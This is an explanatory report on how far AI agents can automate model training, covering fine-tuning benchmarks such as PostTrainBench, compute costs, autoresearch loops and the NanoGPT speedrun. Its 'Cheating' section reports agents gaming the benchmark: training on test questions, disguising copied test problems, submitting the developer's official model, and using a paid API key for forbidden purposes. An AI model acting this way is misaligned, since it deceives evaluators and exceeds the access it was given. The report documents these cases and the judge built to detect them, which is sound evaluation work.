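# Could AI Move from Fine-Tuning Models to Training Base Models and Designing Architectures?

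## What separates fine-tuning a model from training a new one?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes in a passage as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Developers build systems such as ChatGPT and Claude by training such a network in stages, first on an enormous body of general text and then on much smaller sets of examples and exercises that turn it into an assistant. AI agents are language models running in a loop with tools that let them write code, launch experiments and act on the results. They can already train an existing model further for a task with few people involved. Training a new model from scratch and designing a new kind of network differ from this work, and from each other, mostly in how much an experiment costs and how far anyone can trust its result.

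### From random numbers to an assistant

Every training run needs an architecture, data and an optimizer. The architecture specifies which operations the network performs and how they connect. Almost all current language models use some variant of the transformer, whose central operation, attention, lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. The optimizer is the procedure that adjusts them. The network predicts a token, the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token, and the optimizer shifts every parameter slightly in whichever direction would have made the right token more likely. The learning rate sets the size of the shift and usually follows a schedule over the run. The training recipe is everything that defines a run apart from the architecture,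 including the data, optimizer, schedule, starting values and many other settings.

Pretraining is the run that begins with random parameters and ends with a base model, a network that continues text and is not yet much use as an assistant. Its yardstick is the pretraining loss, the average error in predicting unseen text. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given the tokens before it)

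so the loss falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually occur. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.0 means that the right token gets a probability of about 37% on (geometric) average; at 0.9 it gets about 41%. Log-perplexity is another name for the same quantity.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually complete account of the whole process. The team's largest model has about 375 billion parameters but uses only 23.6 billion for each token, because it sends each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks, a design known as mixture of experts. The team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Mid-training continued the same prediction task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Fine-tuning, which labs also call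 post-training, followed. The team made five specialist copies using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. They then merged the copies into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on demonstrations of good answers.

*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that fine-tuning changes the model's weights, while prompting does not. Fine-tuning ordinarily leaves the architecture unchanged, so if a network has too few layers or a weak mechanism for looking things up in its input, fine-tuning can only help the network make better use of them.

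Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning can give a model abilities that it lacked. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) holds that no amount of later training can bring out a capability that the base model didn't acquire in pretraining. There is decent evidence for this view. *LittleLearner* (2026) pretrained a model only on school material up to fifth grade and then fine-tuned it, ending with reinforcement learning. The model got better at fifth-grade work but only slightly better at anything harder, and adding harder material to the fine-tuning data made no difference. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) describes earlier experiments with a similar result. A model that had seen only error-free mathematics in pretraining could not learn error correction afterwards unless the fine-tuning ran for about as long as pretraining.

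That "unless" matters because it makes the ceiling depend more on budget and data than on principle. There are also counterexamples to the strong view. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) reviews work by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned two functions separately, never saw them combined, and then learned the combination through reinforcement learning. Qu's own tests on three small models suggest that this works only if a model sometimes produces a complete solution, since reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur. Models that could do every step reliably still failed to improve if they never produced a complete solution, but a modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps was enough to start the learning. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that demonstrations richer than the original training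 data can produce behaviour that the base model rarely or never shows. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), networks trained only on fine-tuning data, with no pretraining, still reached respectable scores, though in areas that depend little on general knowledge.

The strong view is probably overstated. Still, at normal fine-tuning budgets, the base model determines most of what is possible, so an agent that only fine-tunes is limited by a model that someone else built.

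### The loop

Automated research on models follows much the same steps at every stage. An agent reads the training code and the record of past attempts, proposes a change, edits the code, trains a model, and gets a score. It keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise discards it and tries something else. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) describes a minimal version, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program, which repeats these steps unattended overnight with a fixed time for each experiment. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger one. For its pretraining task, separate agents worked on the architecture, optimization, data, schedule and systems code, and shared a log of every trial, including crashes. The agents could not edit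 the program that scored them.

Most proposals fail, so a loop like this needs many trials. Across three main runs, the agents of Ning and colleagues submitted 1,197 trials and kept 45 changes, about one in 27. The success rate also tends to fall as the easy gains run out. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) examined public logs of another such system and found that the share of helpful changes fell from 70% in the first two rounds to 43% from the sixth round on. Ning and colleagues say their method requires results to come back quickly enough to shape the next proposals. On one of their tasks, where a trial had ten minutes on eight chips, ten agents working in parallel completed about 18 trials an hour, whereas nobody completes that many pretraining runs of a large model even in a year.

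### What a trial costs

A simple rule gives the computing cost of a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The 6 comes from counting. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, another 4. (The rule ignores some of the cost of attention, and for a mixture of experts only the parameters in use for each token count.)

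Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites this ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter as the best use of a fixed amount of training compute, although developers now train far past it to get small models that are cheap to run. An H100, the Nvidia chip that much of this research uses, effectively performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports training a 32-billion-parameter model at 1,960 tokens per second per H100, which works out to 3.8 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At the rounded rate, the small model needs 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours, on one chip. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a round figure for the frontier, needs about 69 million chip-hours, or about four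 weeks on 100,000 chips.

In a typical fine-tuning test, the *PostTrainBench* of Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), an agent gets ten hours on one H100.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | H100-hours by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget of a fine-tuning test (Rank and colleagues) | at most 1.4 × 10^19 | 10 |
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 | 83 |
| 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens (Allen-Zhu) | 4.8 × 10^22 | 33,000 |
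| Pretraining of the largest *K2-Horizon* model | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.5 million |
| A frontier run | 10^26 | 69 million |

Ten chip-hours are enough to fine-tune a four-billion-parameter model on about 600 million tokens, a large amount for fine-tuning. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would pretrain a model of about 350 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Actual training runs take somewhat more chip time than the rule estimates. Allen-Zhu reports about 40,000 hours on H200 chips, roughly $100,000, for each run in the 8-billion-parameter row. For the main pretraining phase of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rule gives about 730,000 chip-hours. Ettinger and colleagues report days and chip counts that come to about 980,000, including crashes and restarts.

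Fine-tuning can take a lot of computing. Rank and colleagues note that official fine-tuning pipelines take thousands of chip-hours, and the Olmo team later continued a single reinforcement-learning run for 21 days on 224 chips, which is over 110,000 chip-hours. The sharper difference is that developers can repeat fine-tuning at full scale more often than pretraining. Of the 56 days that the Olmo team spent on their first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, about 47 went to the base model and nine to fine-tuning. In those nine days they ran stages several times, including a 36-hour test of four learning rates side by side. They did the main pretraining once, with a recipe that they had worked out on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Developers can therefore test fine-tuning changes on the very model they mean to improve, but they test changes to a large base model mostly through small-scale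 trials, which are runs of small models meant to predict what a change would do in a large one.

### What the score is worth

Rank and colleagues chose fine-tuning for their test partly because it gives a clear score, which comes from running the same benchmark before and after training. Cheating is possible, but there is little doubt about what the score measures.

Pretraining loss is a precise number available at every step, but it is comparable only on the same data. When the K2 Team changed the mix of text partway through pretraining their largest model, its average loss went from 0.88 to 1.10 almost at once because the new text was different. People also train models to do things like mathematics and programming, not to reach a low loss, and those abilities are hard to measure in small models. Ettinger and colleagues found that models at the scale of their trials can score no better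 than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, so they measured how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, whether or not it would have produced that answer.

Architectures are harder still to compare. Allen-Zhu pretrained 64 models and reports that differences between carefully tuned designs can nearly disappear at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a common size for academic work, but became measurable at one to two trillion tokens. Even then, the $100,000 runs did not give a usable ranking on a very simple reasoning task (working out a birth year from two linked statements), because almost every model was close to guessing. If one trial in 27 produced a useful change, as in Ning and colleagues' work, each useful change would cost about $2.7 million at that scale. Their hit rate may not carry over, but the estimate suggests why the overnight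 loop doesn't simply scale up.

The base model also differs from the finished product. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) found that base-model scores did not reliably predict results after fine-tuning, so it judged each mid-training recipe after putting the model through a short, fixed round of fine-tuning. A small-scale trial of a new base-model design is therefore an uncertain guide to the finished product, both because the model is smaller and because it has not been fine-tuned. Developers usually try to address the size difference with scaling curves, which extrapolate from a series of small models to a large one.

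### Four jobs

"Training a base model" covers at least four jobs that AI might take over, and the K2 project has an example of each.

Tuning the recipe means finding better values for known settings. The K2 Team tested batch size (how much text the model sees between adjustments) on small models, trying nine learning rates for each batch size, and then halved the batch size they had planned for the large model. The evidence was thin, since loss on held-out text improved by 1.1% and 0.4% at two model widths and got 0.1% worse at a third.

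Choosing the data is formally part of the recipe, but it is a large enough task to count separately. The K2 Team chose their data mix based on the benchmark scores they predicted at full scale rather than the scores they measured in small trials. They also generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, so the job now includes writing data as well as selecting it.

Inventing an architecture changes the network itself. In ordinary attention, one fixed operation computes the information that each token passes on. The K2 Team replaced that operation with 64 alternatives, and the network selects four of them for each token. A model with this design and 36 billion total parameters came close to matching a conventional model trained on the same text, while using about a seventh as many parameters per token. The 375-billion-parameter model does not use this design.

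Then somebody has to manage the large training run. A program checked the K2 model's loss every half hour and restarted training from a saved copy when the loss shot up, but the run still had to go back further than the latest copy 40 times during pretraining. The longest of these rewinds discarded 4,217 steps, an estimated 14,000 chip-hours of work. At one point the run restarted from the same copy more than forty times and got past the trouble only after a longer step back. The team deliberately left out a guard against such repeats so that they would alert an engineer, who then decides how far to rewind. An agent doing this job could use a lot of compute on each retry.

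*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI research into scientists' tasks and engineers' tasks. Scientists' tasks include forming hypotheses and deciding which experiments deserve the compute, while engineers' tasks include writing the code and keeping training runs going. All four jobs involve both kinds of task. Inventing architectures leans towards science, and carrying out the large training run leans towards engineering, though it occasionally requires a judgement call with a lot of money at stake.

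Agents can already run the loop when the whole budget is ten chip-hours and a benchmark measures the result. It is unclear how many of the four jobs they can do when a single trial takes thousands or millions of chip-hours and has to be judged from a smaller, partly trained model. An agent that tunes a known recipe well, or even finds a new design that beats the old one in a small model, has not yet improved a frontier base model.

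## How well can AI agents fine-tune models on their own?

An AI agent given a small base model and ten hours can usually fine-tune the model to score much higher on one chosen test, but the model's own developers still get much better results from fine-tuning. Most of the evidence comes from *PostTrainBench*, which Rank and colleagues published in March 2026, and from later work that uses it.

### The test and its scoring

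In each run, the agent receives a base model, a benchmark, one H100 chip and unrestricted internet access, but no starter code, training data or human help. It has to find its own data, write the training program and leave a working model in a particular folder before time runs out. Rank and colleagues use four base models (Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, SmolLM3 with 3 billion, and Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion) and seven benchmarks. Each run starts from one base model and produces a separate model for one benchmark, which makes 28 runs per agent.

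The agent may read the benchmark's questions and run its scoring script any number of times, but it may not train on the questions, alter the script, or fine-tune or submit any model other than the one it received.

For the overall score, Rank and colleagues average an agent's results over the four base models and then weight the seven benchmarks:

weight of a benchmark ∝ 1 / (score of official fine-tuned models − score of untouched base models)

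The weights add up to 1. The official models are the versions that the developers fine-tuned, and a point counts for more on a benchmark where that fine-tuning raised the score less. One point in competition mathematics is worth three in function calling. But each benchmark's weight multiplied by the developers' gain is the same, about 6.2 points. An agent that fully catches up with the developers on function calling therefore earns as much as one that catches up on competition mathematics, even though catching up on function calling turned out to be far easier.

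The first results, in percent, were these:

| Benchmark | Weight | Untouched base models | Same models, examples in the prompt | Best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | Official fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.23 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.22 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy (medical dialogue) | 0.18 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
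| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 0.11 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.09 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| ArenaHard-Writing (creative writing) | 0.09 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 0.07 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

### What the 23.2% consisted of

The best agent tripled the score of the untouched base models. This is less impressive than it sounds, because base models often fail these tests by not putting their answers in the form the scoring script requires. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test, the base models scored 8.5%, while guessing would give 25%. Rank and colleagues therefore also tested the base models with a few worked examples in the prompt and no training, which raised the average score to 18.1%.

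The agent's remaining lead of 5.1 points comes entirely from function calling, where it scored 74 points higher than the prompted models, adding about 5.5 points to the average (74 × 0.0746). On the other six benchmarks combined, ten hours of training did slightly worse than a few examples in the prompt. Even compared with the untouched models, about a third of the agent's gain came from function calling, and another quarter came from raising GPQA scores to roughly the level of guessing. Epoch AI, a research organization that plots scores from the public leaderboard, describes the average as a measure of broad competence at fine-tuning, which seems generous for the early scores.

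A model that answers properly without examples is still more useful than one that needs them. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought approaching 50% would probably take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

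### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues published a condensed record of one run, in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. The agent first wrote a to-do list, checked the time and the chip, and tested the base model on 20 problems, none of which the model solved.

The agent then searched the web for a public set of programming exercises and wrote a training script. The script used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. It also filtered out any exercise with a function name on a list of more than 70 from HumanEval, to keep test problems out of the training data.

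The agent then lost more than half of its ten-hour run to a training job that was too long to finish. The job was set to go through 203,178 examples twice, which would have taken almost 15 hours. It was 38% done after five hours and 43 minutes, then hit a time limit and stopped. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and a single pass, and this time training finished.

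The new model wouldn't load for testing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 also handles images and so needs an extra configuration file, which it downloaded from the original model's page. The model then scored 28.7% on 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained again on 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 37.3%. It copied the result into the final folder. The run took 104 turns over nine hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Opus fees.

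The improvement is real, although the starting and final scores come from different numbers of problems. With examples in the prompt, this base model scored only 0.5% on HumanEval, so prompting alone could not have produced the gain. The agent debugged competently but planned less well. A rough estimate in the first few minutes would have saved more than half the available time.

Many other agents had the opposite problem and quit early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two or three hours. When Rank and colleagues gave agents 20 hours, the agents often stopped before the tenth, and the team abandoned the longer runs.

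### Beating Google at one task

In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a function-calling benchmark, where Google's own fine-tuned version scored 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3 to score 91% on the same benchmark, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version.

Function calling suits a short, narrow training effort. Given a request and a function's description, the model has to write a call with the correct syntax and arguments, which a few hours of training on demonstrations can teach. Google's team used far more compute, but its model also had to hold conversations, write code, work in many languages and refuse dangerous requests. The agent didn't have to preserve its model's other abilities, and nobody tested whether the model still had them.

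Even when agents fine-tuned models for a single benchmark, scores stayed low on the harder ones. No agent averaged more than 5.0% in competition mathematics or 10.2% in creative writing, compared with 29.2% and 70.2% for the official models. The overall comparison also favors the agents more than it appears to, because it compares 28 specialized models with four general-purpose ones.

### Cheating

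Agents broke the rules fairly often, although nothing in their instructions encouraged it. The most common violation was training on test data. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training script as "synthetic" examples and in one case changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 read the grading criteria for the medical benchmark and wrote training data to match them.

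Kimi K2.5 also submitted somebody else's work. After several failed attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B, it handed in the model's official fine-tuned version and explained this in a note in the script.

Some benchmarks use an OpenAI model as a grader, so the agents were given an API key with paid access to OpenAI's models and told to use it only for grading. Two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that using the key to generate training data was against the rules. Around the seventh hour, after repeated failures, it used the key for that purpose anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the instruction had by then dropped out of the text still available to the agent.

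Rank and colleagues had another AI agent, based on GPT-5.1 Codex, read the code from each run and decide whether it had used test data or a forbidden model. A run that failed either check got the untouched base model's score. Cheating therefore doesn't help an agent that gets caught, but an agent that has failed to improve the model loses nothing by trying. They acknowledge that the judge can also miss cheating or flag legitimate runs.

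In a later batch of agents, the judge flagged 23 cases of contamination, 12 of them in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding things to exploit. Their results support that only weakly, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall with 21.6% and had no violations. Some cases may have been accidental. The public copy of the function-calling benchmark labels its test questions as training data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on them. The penalties probably help explain why an agent that reached 89% in one run averaged only 30.8% on that benchmark.

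### How much of the skill comes from the tools?

Agents can do better when people narrow their choices. In *LaMDAgent*, an early example, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2025) built an agent around GPT-4o. At each step it chose either to run supervised fine-tuning on one of several prepared data sets or to merge two existing models, without writing any training code. It repeated this 100 times, seeing the score after each choice. The agent raised a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy in using tools by 9.0 points without hurting its ability to follow instructions.

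In a separate experiment on arithmetic, common sense and reading, Yano and colleagues replaced the agent's choices with random ones, and the average score fell by 1.9 points. It fell by 12.9 points when they removed fine-tuning from the agent's options, which people had supplied. Having the right options mattered much more than choosing well among them.

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom than that, but supplied them with procedures and scripts based on what experienced engineers know. These covered preparing data, training, evaluation, and planning with a log. The agent had to use a specific training program and do a small test run before a large one. After each evaluation, it had to read 15 random answers and decide whether the failures came from the data, the training or the way it was running the model. With these tools, GPT-5.4 scored 26.9% on *PostTrainBench*,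 compared with 23.2% when it had only a command line. The weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved more, from 12.1% to 19.6%.

Yu and colleagues also removed the tools one at a time, using only the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The agent scored 32.6% with the full set and 26.7% with only the command line. It scored 24.0% without the evaluation tools and 20.2% without the training tools. Oddly, the agent did worse with three of the four tools than with none. Perhaps the procedures depend on one another, or perhaps the results are noisy because there were so few runs. The evaluation tools did clearly reduce the share of failed evaluation commands, from 22.8% to 7.6%.

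A model can also learn much of the human know-how packaged in this way. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, built 281 fine-tuning tasks from published research and an existing collection of tests, and had stronger models attempt them. They kept 324 sessions that improved the target model and were free of cheating and common blunders, then fine-tuned an open model with 35 billion parameters on those sessions. Its *PostTrainBench* score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%. Before this fine-tuning, the model had completed at least one training job in only 15 of the 28 runs, even with the *AutoTrainess* tools. Afterwards it did so in all 28, and it improved the base model in 26.

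The mistakes that Gao and colleagues filtered out were basic. In a sample of 100 sessions by leading models, 23 produced a model that didn't stop writing when its answer was complete, because the agent had not set the token that marks the end of an answer. Another 22 used too little data. Extra written guidance cut these numbers to 14 and 3, respectively. Attempts to improve models at hard mathematics rarely worked, so few examples passed the filter, and the trained agent made no progress on competition problems in a shorter, five-hour version of the test. This fits the earlier evidence that normal fine-tuning adds little to what a base model can already do.

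### Where the scores stand

Scores on PostTrainBench have risen fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, got 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% within about half a year. In July 2026 the PostTrainBench team released version 1.1, hardened against cheating. Gao and colleagues reported in November that the official results on that version include 28.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, 32.0% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.6 had closed 36% of the gap between the untouched base models and the official models, and Opus 4.8 closed 60%.

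Gao and colleagues also ran several agents with the *AutoTrainess* tools. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 29.5%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4%. Stronger models than these were in use by late 2026, so the best achievable score is probably higher.

Part of the rise came from training the small model on a larger model's answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in ten of its runs, mostly for the medical and writing benchmarks. The rules allow it as long as the larger model runs locally, and Gao and colleagues point out that it may be an easy way to raise a score. It is also a sensible way to make a good small model. But a lab training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to use as a teacher, so this part of the progress is weak evidence about automating work at the frontier.

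Agents have used reinforcement learning less than supervised fine-tuning. In the first round of *PostTrainBench*, nearly all agents relied on supervised fine-tuning and spent their effort revising the data and settings, writing up to ten versions of the same script. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage after supervised training. Sonnet 4.6 did so in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%.

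Newer benchmarks directly test how well agents can fine-tune models. In Gao and colleagues' Agent² RL-Bench, agents design, write, debug and run a complete reinforcement-learning pipeline within a fixed budget. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) includes a larger exercise, in which the agent has 12 hours on four Nvidia GB300 chips to make GLM-4.7-Flash a better coding agent. It must divide the chips between generating attempts and training the model on them, and that division largely determines how many updates the model gets. The final score depends partly on 100 tasks that the agent never sees, which removes the easiest way to cheat.

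### Which of these skills pretraining needs

Pretraining a model takes many of the same skills as fine-tuning one, including finding and cleaning data, keeping test questions out of it, estimating how long a job will take, and keeping records that show which change helped. Dividing chips between competing jobs matters even more in a large training run than in *Singularity-Bench*. Agents were clumsy at several of these tasks in early 2026 but have improved quickly, with better tools as well as better models. Ordinary engineering mistakes therefore seem to be a shrinking obstacle.

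These tests leave out other parts of pretraining. The agent doesn't choose an architecture or starting values for the parameters, because it begins with a network that already works. If its result scores below the base model, the official scoring uses the base model's score instead. The agent also doesn't have to assemble general training text on anything like the necessary scale. In the HumanEval run, 30,000 exercises from a ready-made public collection were enough, whereas a large base model needs trillions of tokens of mixed text, and somebody has to decide on the mixture. The agent also works on a single chip, so it doesn't have to keep thousands of them running together for weeks.

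Fine-tuning also costs so little that an agent can fail on most of its attempts and still make progress. In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 ran 522 rounds of training across 28 runs, about 19 per run, and only one round in five improved the score. A full ten-hour run costs at most about $30 in chip time. A serious pretraining run costs far more, so an agent would need to be much better at deciding what not to try, a skill that *PostTrainBench* hardly rewards.

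Finally, *PostTrainBench* agents never have to apply a result from a small-scale trial to a larger model. Yano and colleagues came closest to testing this when they tried to save computing by searching for good pipelines at a smaller scale. Searching with less data worked well, but searching with a smaller model and applying the result to a larger one caused new problems. If recipes don't transfer reliably between model sizes in fine-tuning, where the larger model already exists, there is little reason to assume they will in pretraining.

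## Can AI agents improve the training of small base models?

AI agents can already speed up the training of small base models, mostly by tuning and combining published methods. The best evidence comes from public contests in which a complete pretraining run takes only minutes, so an agent can make hundreds of attempts. In one contest, the strongest agent made about four-fifths of the progress that people had made from the same starting point. Agents have gained only about 1% where people had already removed most of the inefficiency.

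### One file, five minutes

In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, a project in which an AI agent tries to improve the training of a small model. The agent may edit only one file, which contains the network's architecture, the optimizer and the settings. After each edit, the model trains for exactly five minutes on one chip, and the agent keeps or reverts the change depending on how well the new model predicts held-out text. Karpathy called the project "part code, part sci-fi, and a pinch of psychosis" in the announcement, which is reprinted in Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*.

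The score is bits per byte, a relative of pretraining loss. Loss is an average per token, so it isn't comparable between models that cut text into tokens differently. Longer tokens are harder to predict, but each one covers more text. Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing by the length of the text itself:

bits per byte = −Σ log₂ p(token, given the tokens before it) / number of bytes in the text

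Suppose one model has a loss of 3.2 per token with tokens that average four bytes, and another has a loss of 4.0 per token with tokens that average five. Both score about 1.15 bits per byte, so they predict the text equally well. A lower score is better, and uncompressed text takes eight bits per byte.

The five-minute limit gives every trial the same training time, but it also favors changes that help quickly. Faster code, or a smaller model that gets through more text, can beat a design that would do better after five hours. Two runs of the same code also end with slightly different scores, so the agent keeps some changes that scored better only by chance. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, mentions that autoresearch sped up nanochat, Karpathy's small language-model project, but classes this as an anecdote.

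### A convergence proof that doesn't work

In *AutoResearch-RL*, Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026) trained the agent as well as the model. They used reinforcement learning to update the agent after each experiment, so that it learns which kinds of edit tend to help. A monitor fits a curve to the loss during each run and stops runs that look hopeless. They report that 101 experiments in one night cut bits per byte from 2.847 to 2.681, compared with 2.734 for an agent without this training and 2.791 for random changes to the settings. They also say that the loop provably converges to the best score it can reach.

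The proof doesn't show this. Jain and colleagues assume that every experiment has some minimum chance of beating the best score so far. They note that the best score can't get worse, since the loop discards failures, and can't fall below zero. A score that only falls and has a floor must settle somewhere, but the proof doesn't establish that it settles at the lowest achievable score. For example, a loop could improve with every experiment, first by 0.01, then by 0.005, then by 0.0025 and so on. Its total gain would never exceed 0.02, even if some other design would be better by 0.2.

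The theorem also treats the experiments as independent draws. If they all came from one fixed pool, the chance that the newest of n experiments was the best so far would be about 1 in n. That chance shrinks towards zero, which breaks the assumption that it stays above some minimum. The weaker claim that an agent will eventually find the best edit if it keeps trying every possible one is true, but it is also true of random typing. Jain and colleagues' own figures show that returns fell quickly. The first 101 experiments lowered the score by 0.166, and about 2,000 more, over a week, lowered it by only another 0.073.

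Their measurements don't deserve much weight either. They say they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, whose weights Anthropic has not released. A score of 2.8 is also strangely poor. The basic recipe in Parameter Golf, a contest that uses text from the same collection, scores 1.22. It uses 16 times as much chip time, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. In one place, the reward formula, as printed, also rewards the agent for making the model worse.

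### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a more useful source because it has two years of public history. Contestants compete to train a small model, originally GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text in the least time on eight H100 chips. At that loss, the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of just under 4%. Contestants can change the architecture, optimizer, settings and low-level code.

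Training took 45 minutes when the contest began in May 2024. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and brought it down to 1.43 minutes, about 31 times faster. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing ideas another 3.0 times, and ideas that contestants invented another 1.6 times. (The three factors multiply to roughly the total.)

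The most influential invention was Muon, an optimizer that evens out each update to a weight matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it. It was introduced in the third record, and developers later used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, most of which applied published research. About a third of the later records were inventions.

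In 2025, researchers were still testing whether agents could repeat what people had done. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 19 tasks, each with the previous record's code and, in some versions, a hint about the next improvement. By March 2026, four official records credited an AI agent alongside a person. One of these agents, Station, found that the compiled code was ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR rates all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but adds that four randomly chosen human records from the same period would look much the same.

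### Fewer steps with the same network

On a separate track of the speedrun, the model, architecture and data are fixed. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the initial values and related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28, regardless of how long each step takes.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, first ran agents on this track in the spring. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 carried out about 10,000 training runs using about 14,000 chip-hours. Opus got down to 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. The company's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents but sometimes because the agents had broken rules or fixated on one method. The agents could read other contestants' submissions, and Opus's best recipe included Contra-Muon,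 a variant of Muon it found in one of them. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent beat the baseline.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment that the company ran in August without internet access. Eighteen models made 153 autonomous runs, each on eight H200 chips. Some runs lasted more than eight days, and an eight-day run uses about 1,500 chip-hours, or 150 times the budget of a *PostTrainBench* run. The agents started from a tuned recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human submission needed a claimed 2,600.

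| Best run | Steps | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 3,290 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Human record | 2,600 | 100% |

Fable 5's result is easy to misread as "82% of the human level". The percentage is the share of the known improvement that Fable recovered:

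(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7%

Fable's recipe needs about 5% more training steps than the human one. Neither number measures how good a researcher Fable is. The human record builds on the work of many people who could read each other's submissions, while Fable worked offline. But Fable knew from the start that a better method existed, and the 2,726 figure comes from its best run, after almost nine days. After one day it had reached 3,010 steps, closing 41% of the gap.

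Prime Intellect made at least three attempts with most models and continued only the most promising. After a day, two attempts by the same model were typically about 54 steps apart, so the ten-step difference between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is too small to show which is better. The gap between Fable and the other models is much too large to be explained by this variation.

### What the agents tried

Almost all the models found the same kinds of improvement. They rescaled the optimizer's updates, put upper and lower limits on the size of weights and updates, kept the learning rate high for longer, and averaged the weights near the end of training. The strong models did better mainly because they ran their experiments better.

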